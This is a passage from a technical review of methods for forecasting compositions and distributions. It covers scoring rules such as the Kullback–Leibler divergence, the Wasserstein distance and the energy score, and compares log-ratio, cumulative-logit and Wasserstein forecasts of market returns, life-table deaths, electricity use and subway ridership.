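| Ranked probability score | 0.0009 | 0.0064 | A |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.03 | 0.08 | A |

Forecast A misplaces three percentage points, which makes the smallest share two and a half times its actual value. Forecast B misplaces eight points between the two large shares, so the relative errors are modest. A retailer ordering stock would probably prefer A, while someone watching for the third brand to disappear would prefer B.

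The best forecast under the Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the direction of the divergence. When the outcome's shares are the weights, as above, the arithmetic mean minimises the expected divergence. If the forecast's shares are the weights instead, the best forecast is the closed geometric mean. The first version allows zeros in the outcome, but it is infinite if the forecast is zero for a part that turns out to be positive. The Aitchison distance is undefined if either the outcome or the forecast contains a zero.

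The ranked probability score takes account of the order of the bins. It doubles when a misplaced peak is two bins away instead of one, as the Wasserstein distance did in the five-bin example. But the forecast that minimises its expected value is still the arithmetic mean rather than the quantile average, because the score squares differences in cumulative shares.

### Scoring probabilities against one outcome

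Forecast probabilities for an election can be compared only with the winner, a single category c, because nobody observes the true probabilities. Three of the scores still apply if y is 1 for that category and 0 elsewhere. Squared error becomes the Brier score, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes the logarithmic score, −ln p_c. The formula for the ranked probability score does not change.

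If Forecasts A and B were probabilities and the third category occurred, their logarithmic scores would be 3.00 and 3.91. A single event is weak evidence of which forecaster is better, so these scores need to be averaged over many events.

A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by stating their true probabilities. The Brier, logarithmic and ranked probability scores are proper, but the Wasserstein distance is not. If three ordered categories have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, stating them gives an expected Wasserstein distance of 0.82 from the category that occurs. Putting all the probability on the first category gives 0.70, so a forecaster gets a lower, better score by claiming false certainty. The expected ranked probability score is 0.41 for the true probabilities and 0.70 for the certain forecast.

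Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, show that the problem can persist when the outcome is a histogram made from several observations. When a single observation is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the true distribution has an expected Wasserstein distance of 1/3 from it, while a forecast with all its mass at 1/2 has an expected distance of only 1/4. In their simulations, forecasts concentrated on a few evenly spaced points kept an advantage over the true distribution in samples of up to 25 observations. The advantage disappears as the sample size tends to infinity.

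They recommend squared differences between cumulative functions or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, both of which are proper for any sample size. Their printed formula for the divergence weights by the forecast, but the version that follows from the logarithmic score weights by the outcome. Others have continued to use the Wasserstein distance for this purpose. *Ranking IPCC Models Using the Wasserstein Distance* (2020), for example, applies it to several climate variables at once.

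Whether the objection applies depends on what the outcome represents. If the quantity to forecast is a life table or a complete count of car sales, the Wasserstein distance is a legitimate loss, and the quantile average is the best forecast under it. If a histogram of 78 returns is used in place of an unknown underlying distribution, a forecast may score a low Wasserstein distance partly because it is too narrow.

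### Scoring a distribution over compositions

A forecaster who gives a whole distribution of possible compositions needs a score that also covers its spread. The energy score is:

average distance from X to y − ½ · average distance from X to X′

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution, and y is the composition that occurs. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) explains that a forecast with no spread would minimise the expected value of the first term, while the second term improves the score as spread increases. Together, the two terms ensure that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe.

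The forecaster in the earlier example thinks that (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) are equally likely. The straight-line distance between these compositions is 0.424. Whichever occurs, the average distances from X to the outcome and from X to X′ are both 0.212, so the score is 0.212 − 0.212/2 = 0.106. Reporting only the arithmetic mean would score 0.212. Putting all the probability on one of the two compositions would also score 0.212 on average.

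With one variable, the energy score reduces to the continuous ranked probability score. *Flexible Transformations for Bayesian Score Calibration* (2026) notes that the energy score is easy to compute from simulated draws and is strictly proper if the average size of the draws is finite. Strictly proper means that only the true distribution gives the best expected score. Shares always meet the finite-average condition because they cannot exceed one.

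The result also depends on which distance the formula uses. Lakhani (2026), in *The Coupled Scaled Dirichlet Distribution*, converts compositions of futures trading to log-ratio coordinates before scoring them, which gives more weight to relative errors in small shares. Lakhani also reports a variogram score, which tests the dependence between coordinates more directly by comparing the forecast and actual differences between pairs of them.

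Katz and Maierhofer instead add up the absolute differences between shares, so their score is a sum of continuous ranked probability scores, one for each part. It is still proper, but it is the same for any two forecasts that give each share the same distribution, even if they disagree about which shares rise together. It therefore can't detect wrong covariances in a Dirichlet model, which can make the model's interval for a coalition's combined vote too narrow. A score that uses the straight-line distance between the vectors can detect them, as can a score for the combined share itself.

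## Forecast comparisons on deaths by age, market returns and electricity use

The most direct comparison of log-ratio and quantile methods uses stock-market returns. Studies of deaths by age compare log-ratios with cumulative logits. The newest smoothing methods have been tested only against other methods for whole distributions and against simple seasonal forecasts.

### Market returns

In *Forecasting of density functions with an application to cross-sectional and intraday returns*, Kokoszka, Miao and colleagues (2019) compared two new methods with two existing ones. One new method takes the clr of each estimated density, compresses the curves into principal components and forecasts the components' weights. The other applies a modified log quantile density transform instead of the clr.

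One of the two existing methods comes from *Dynamics of financial returns densities* (Horta and Ziegelmann, 2018), which found that a process with only two dimensions could describe how Brazilian return distributions change. This method forecasts the densities without transforming them, replaces negative values with zero and rescales the result. The other method fits a skewed t distribution, a bell curve with heavy and unequal tails, to each period's returns and forecasts its parameters with a VAR.

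Zhang and colleagues report that the log quantile density transform performed best in most of these comparisons. They repeated the comparisons with Wasserstein autoregression added. Their data included five-minute returns on the XLK fund and on Bovespa, the Brazilian share index, for 305 trading days from September 2009. They also used monthly returns from April 2004 to December 2017 for the companies in the Dow Jones and S&P 500 indices, where each observation is the distribution of returns across companies. Every forecast was for the next day or month.

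The table gives two of their five scores. Wasserstein distances are in units of 0.0001 for the daily distributions and 0.01 for the monthly ones.

| Data | Score | clr | Log quantile density | Wasserstein autoregression | Horta–Ziegelmann | Skewed t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLK | Kullback–Leibler | 0.323 | 0.383 | 0.176 | 0.283 | 0.267 |
| XLK | Wasserstein | 4.04 | 3.97 | 3.32 | 3.97 | 4.16 |
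| Bovespa | Kullback–Leibler | 0.227 | 0.426 | 0.253 | 0.401 | 0.275 |
| Bovespa | Wasserstein | 3.08 | 3.09 | 3.92 | 4.47 | 4.13 |
| Dow Jones | Kullback–Leibler | 0.666 | 1.042 | 0.645 | 1.307 | 1.359 |
| Dow Jones | Wasserstein | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.59 | 3.99 | 3.82 |
| S&P 500 | Kullback–Leibler | 0.316 | 0.425 | 0.445 | 0.532 | 0.556 |
| S&P 500 | Wasserstein | 6.45 | 4.78 | 7.37 | 6.94 | 6.67 |

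The clr column shows results for a version that standardizes the data. A version without this step did slightly better on the Dow Jones and slightly worse elsewhere.

Five scores on four data sets make 20 comparisons. The clr, counting both of its versions, had the lowest error in nine, the log quantile density transform in six and Wasserstein autoregression in four. The clr and Wasserstein autoregression tied in the remaining one. When only the four older methods are compared, the clr had the lowest error in 11 of the 20. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier success of the log quantile density transform, unless the 2019 count used other scores.

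The best method also depended on how the score treats the tails. On XLK, the log quantile density transform had the worst Kullback–Leibler divergence but the best Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence can become very large when a forecast gives almost no probability to returns that occur. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays moderate in that case because it compares the forecast and the outcome with their average. The transform probably forecast the middle of the distribution well and the tails badly, which would fit the earlier objections to it.

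Wasserstein autoregression did not always have the lowest error, even when error was measured by Wasserstein distance. Its error was 27% higher than the clr's on Bovespa and 54% higher than the log quantile density transform's on the S&P 500. For the results in the table, Zhang and colleagues chose its number of lags and length of history by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Choosing them by Wasserstein distance instead lowered the Wasserstein error by about 2% on those two data sets and raised it by about 2% on the other two.

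Zhang and colleagues suggest that Bovespa and the S&P 500 may have been less stationary, because the distributions in those series lay further from their average, at 4.26 for Bovespa against 4.05 for XLK, and 572 for the S&P 500 against 421 for the Dow Jones. But a series can vary widely around a fixed average without drifting, and Bovespa's figure is only 5% higher than XLK's. The method also used short histories, of 20 or 62 days for the daily data and 12 to 48 months for the monthly data, so its average could follow a slow drift.

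Zhang and colleagues also tried a more flexible autoregression, in which the deviation at each rank can depend on past deviations at all the other ranks. It did worse than the simpler model in 19 of the 20 comparisons.

The comparisons included no simple baseline, such as repeating the latest distribution. That is a serious omission for returns, because one volatile day often follows another. Some differences are also tiny. On the Dow Jones, Wasserstein autoregression beat the better clr version by 1% in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which could easily be chance.

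### Life-table deaths and Oeppen's method

The number of people who die at 90 in a given year depends partly on how many were born 90 years earlier. Life-table deaths remove this effect, because every table starts from the same 100,000 births. If lₓ people survive to age x and their probability of dying before the next birthday is qₓ, then:

dₓ = lₓ · qₓ and lₓ₊₁ = lₓ − dₓ

Here dₓ is the number of life-table deaths at age x. A lower risk of death at one age moves deaths to later ages. For example, if 8% of 100,000 people die before 60 and 25% of the survivors die before 80, there are 8,000 deaths before 60, 23,000 between 60 and 80, and 69,000 after 80. If the risk between 60 and 80 falls to 20%, the deaths become 8,000, 18,400 and 73,600.

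Jim Oeppen proposed forecasting these deaths with log-ratios in 2008. Shang and Haberman (2019), in *Forecasting age distribution of death counts*, set out the method as follows:

1. For each age, take the geometric mean of deaths over all years. Divide each year's deaths by these means and close the result.
2. Take the clr across ages.
3. Use principal components to find the age pattern that explains most of the change, and compute its weight in each year.
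4. Forecast the weight as a single time series.
5. Invert the clr, multiply by the geometric means from step 1 and close again.

If the two tables above were for successive years and the forecaster continued the change in the weight, the next table would have 7.9%, 14.5% and 77.6% of deaths in the three groups. With one pattern, the log-ratios between ages always change in the same proportions to each other, and the weight determines only how fast they change.

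The method adapts Lee and Carter's 1992 mortality model, which applies a single pattern to the logarithms of death rates. Shang and Haberman extended it by allowing more patterns, as Hyndman and Ullah had done for death rates in 2007.

### The Australian test

Shang and Haberman tested the extended method on Australian life tables. They fitted it to data from 1921 to 1994, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and repeated this with one more year of data each time until the record ended in 2014. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error over all ages and horizons. The clr and Hyndman–Ullah rows use exponential smoothing to forecast the weights.

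| Method | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| clr, six patterns | 14.60 | 18.37 |
| clr, one pattern for women and two for men | 20.65 | 25.48 |
| Straight-line drift in the clr at each age | 16.59 | 23.60 |
| Hyndman–Ullah | 16.71 | 24.64 |
| Lee–Carter | 26.54 | 38.61 |
| Latest table repeated | 30.04 | 38.18 |

The number of patterns mattered a great deal. A rule that keeps enough patterns to explain 85% of the variation chose one for women and two for men, and the resulting forecasts were worse than simply extending each age's clr in a straight line. With six patterns, the clr method beat that baseline by 12% for women and 22% for men. (Shang and Haberman's text prefers the random walk without drift for point forecasts, but their table shows that the version with drift was far more accurate.)

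The Lee–Carter and Hyndman–Ullah methods may have been at a disadvantage because they forecast death rates, which Shang and Haberman then converted into life-table deaths with an approximation that may be poor at old ages. The score also suits log-ratio methods because it treats relative errors alike at all ages, as does fitting to logarithms. A 10% error at age 10, when very few people die, counts as much as a 10% error at age 85.

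### Log-ratios against cumulative logits

In their 24-country study, Shang and Haberman compared the clr with the cumulative logit method. They held back the last 20 years of each country's record and forecast 1 to 20 years ahead. Both methods used principal components and exponential smoothing. They scored the point forecasts with a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds the divergences in both directions. The averages below are over all horizons, for forecasts using six patterns. The rows without Iceland are recalculated from the published country figures.

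| Populations | clr | Cumulative logit | Countries where cumulative logit was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.0308 | 0.0140 | 18 of 24 |
| Women, without Iceland | 0.0160 | 0.0122 | 17 of 23 |
| Men | 0.0341 | 0.0167 | 19 of 24 |
| Men, without Iceland | 0.0256 | 0.0154 | 18 of 23 |

The cumulative logit method more than halved the average error, but Iceland accounts for 78% of the reduction for women and 43% for men. Iceland's population is so small that one or two deaths can multiply the share of deaths at a young age, and logarithms magnify such changes. Without Iceland, the method still has a clear advantage, reducing the error by 24% for women and 40% for men. However, neighbouring countries share many of the same shocks, so they are not independent tests.

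Part of the cumulative logit method's advantage came from how the number of patterns was chosen. It won in 46 of the 48 populations when an automatic rule chose the number, and in 37 when six patterns were used. The automatic rule usually kept too few, which reduced accuracy more for the clr.

The clr steps published in this study also differ from those in the Australian one. They divide each age's deaths by that age's geometric mean over the years and take logarithms, but they don't divide by the geometric mean across ages or rescale the final forecast. If the calculations followed these steps exactly, the clr forecasts would not generally have summed to one. Any error in the total would then have added to the divergence, biasing the comparison against the clr.

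The symmetric divergence gives much more weight to ages with many deaths than the percentage error does. The clr's success in Australia and its defeat here were therefore measured with different scores, and against different competitors. The 24-country comparison also omits the straight-line baseline that did so well in Australia.

The advantage was smaller for 80% prediction intervals. With six patterns, the cumulative logit method lowered the average interval score from 575 to 523 for women and from 813 to 648 for men. Both methods' coverage differed from 80% by about seven or eight percentage points on average.

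Japanese life tables gave a different ranking in *Constructing prediction intervals for the age distribution of deaths*, which covers horizons of 1 to 15 years. For each transform, there were 12 combinations of model, number of patterns and way of setting the interval. These are the best average scores for 80% intervals:

| | clr | Cumulative logit |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 257 | 280 |
| Men | 235 | 263 |

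All four of these scores came from models that forecast men and women together, whereas the 24-country study forecast each sex separately. When the Japanese study also forecast men separately and chose the number of patterns automatically, the cumulative logit method did much better, with a best score of 280 against 462. So the choice of transform can matter less than whether the model uses what the sexes have in common. Picking the best of 12 combinations after seeing the test results makes both transforms look better than they would in practice, but it gives neither an obvious advantage.

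### Smoothing returns and household electricity

Matsubara and colleagues tested Wasserstein exponential smoothing on 20 series. Ten are daily distributions of five-minute returns on share indices, each covering roughly 4,100 to 7,500 days. The other ten are half-hourly electricity use by London households, each covering 524 to 816 days. For the household series, they first subtracted the average use for each half-hour of the week, estimated from the first 120 days.

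The initial fit used 70% of each series, and the remaining days were forecast one day ahead. The competing models were Wasserstein autoregression, the transport-map model of Zhu and Müller, and two models by Ghodrati and Panaretos that predict one distribution from another.

Smoothing had the lowest average Wasserstein distance on all 20 series. Its error was 5% to 10% below that of the best competitor for the indices and 1% to 13% below for the households. For eight of the ten indices, smoothing was the only method left after a procedure that discards methods with significantly higher losses. It was significantly better than Wasserstein autoregression for only five of the ten households, and for one household its error was 0.1897, compared with 0.1914 for autoregression.

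The ten results are impressively consistent, but they are not independent because the indices share financial crises. The test also suited smoothing. Matsubara and colleagues chose the smoothing weight to minimize squared Wasserstein distance and scored the forecasts with the same kind of distance. They fitted Wasserstein autoregression to all the data up to each refit, which for an index meant averaging over more than 2,800 trading days. Zhang and colleagues had allowed windows as short as 20 days, which would probably have improved its forecasts when volatility changed.

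The comparisons included no log-ratio method and no forecast that repeats yesterday's distribution, which is smoothing with a weight of 1. The last estimated weight was 0.297 for the Dow Jones and 0.699 for one of the households, so the smoothed forecasts differed from yesterday's distribution. The published results don't show how much this improved accuracy.

### Subway riders, electricity clients and retail sales

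Jiang and colleagues did include simple baselines when they tested distributional Holt-Winters. One baseline repeats the latest distribution from the same season, such as the same hour a week earlier. The other averages all past distributions from that season. The data are:

- hourly riders at 424 New York subway stations, with forecasts for 2019
- hourly electricity use by 318 Portuguese clients, with forecasts for 2014
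- the logarithm of monthly turnover in 133 Australian retail series, with forecasts for 2006 to 2018.

Each observation is the distribution across stations, clients or series at one time. Jiang and colleagues forecast one hour or one month ahead and reported the average squared Wasserstein distance:

| Method | Subway | Electricity | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional Holt-Winters | 6,491 | 7,937 | 0.0015 |
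| Latest from same season | 42,480 | 24,857 | 0.0043 |
| Average for same season | 25,566 | 44,964 | 0.6236 |
| Best non-seasonal distributional method | 120,425 | 22,086 | 0.0163 |

Distributional Holt-Winters had a loss 95%, 64% and 91% lower than the best non-seasonal method. These gains come mostly from modelling the season, since a method that uses only the previous hour is unlikely to forecast the morning rush well. The seasonal baselines are a better test, and the loss of Holt-Winters was 75%, 68% and 65% lower than that of the better one. These reductions look larger because the loss is squared. After taking square roots, the subway error was 81 riders an hour, compared with about 160 for the better seasonal baseline, a reduction of about half.

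The subway result was uneven across hours. Holt-Winters beat the latest distribution from the same season in 4,371 of 8,758 hours, about half. Its median loss was 12% lower and its mean loss 85% lower, so most of the gain came from avoiding a limited number of very large errors. Holidays may explain some of these errors. A forecast that copies the same hour last week is wrong on the holiday and again a week later, while Holt-Winters only partly adjusts its seasonal map to the unusual day.

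The trend contributed little to two of the three results. Its estimated smoothing weight was almost zero for the subway and 0.0005 for electricity, so the trend map stayed close to its starting point, the identity map, which leaves every value unchanged. The gains in those two cases must have come mainly from updating the level and the seasonal maps. The retail data also have a weakness, because Jiang and colleagues kept only series with complete records through the test period, and a forecaster in 2005 could not have known which series those would be.

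Wasserstein exponential smoothing was not in these tests, but Jiang and colleagues included it in simulations. When the simulated data had neither trend nor seasonality, the full Holt-Winters method had a squared error only 1.6% higher than simple smoothing. When the data had both, simple smoothing's error was more than 60 times as large as the full method's, and keeping the seasonal maps fixed gave an error about 30 times as large. The data were simulated from the Holt-Winters equations, so these results apply when the method describes the data correctly.

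This comparison also lacked a log-ratio method. Log-ratios would need a density or histogram at each hour, with some treatment of empty bins, but Zhang and colleagues had already estimated densities to apply the clr to returns. Two simpler methods were missing too. One would apply ordinary Holt-Winters to each quantile and sort the results, and the other would forecast each station separately and collect the forecasts into a distribution. The second could use the stations' identities, which a distribution across stations discards, but it would also need to allow for the errors in each station's forecast.

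### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give log-ratio, cumulative-logit and quantile methods the same data and the same information about trends and seasons. For market returns, it would compare clr forecasts and log-ratio smoothing with Wasserstein smoothing over equally long histories. For hourly electricity use, every method needs a seasonal component. The baselines should include the latest distribution, the latest distribution from the same season and, for life tables, a straight-line drift in log-ratios.

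Data preparation needs the same care. Kernel smoothing, which estimates a density by spreading each observation over nearby values, widens a distribution, and binning hides movements within a bin. If one method uses smoothed densities and another uses the original returns, part of the difference in accuracy comes from the preparation. The test should also record how often each method produces negative shares or quantiles out of order, and how the method repairs them.

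Forecasters should evaluate every method on several scores and choose its settings separately for each. If Wasserstein smoothing does best only when Wasserstein distance is used for both fitting and scoring, the result is little evidence of its accuracy on other scores. Forecasters should choose the number of patterns, lags and bins using data from before the test period.

Forecast horizons should match how the forecasts will be used. One-step tests suit a trader who refits a model every day, but they barely test how well a method projects a trend. Simple smoothing repeats the same distribution at every horizon, so its advantage could reverse 20 years ahead on data such as life tables. The mortality studies forecast up to 20 years ahead, but each series provides only one 20-year forecast, compared with 20 one-year forecasts. More starting dates would help, and any significance test should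 keep the countries together when resampling years, because a pandemic or a heatwave affects many of them at once.

Results for each series matter as well as the average, because Iceland and a minority of subway hours changed the means so much. Scoring a quantity that someone will use, such as an annuity price, would also help. Shang and Haberman calculate that underpricing a 20-year annuity by 0.1% would cost an insurer about A$1.56 million on 10,000 policies, each paying an 80-year-old woman A$20,000 a year. They use their forecasts to price such annuities but don't compare the methods by the errors in those prices. An insurer could make that comparison by pricing past annuities with each method's forecasts and checking the prices against the deaths that followed.
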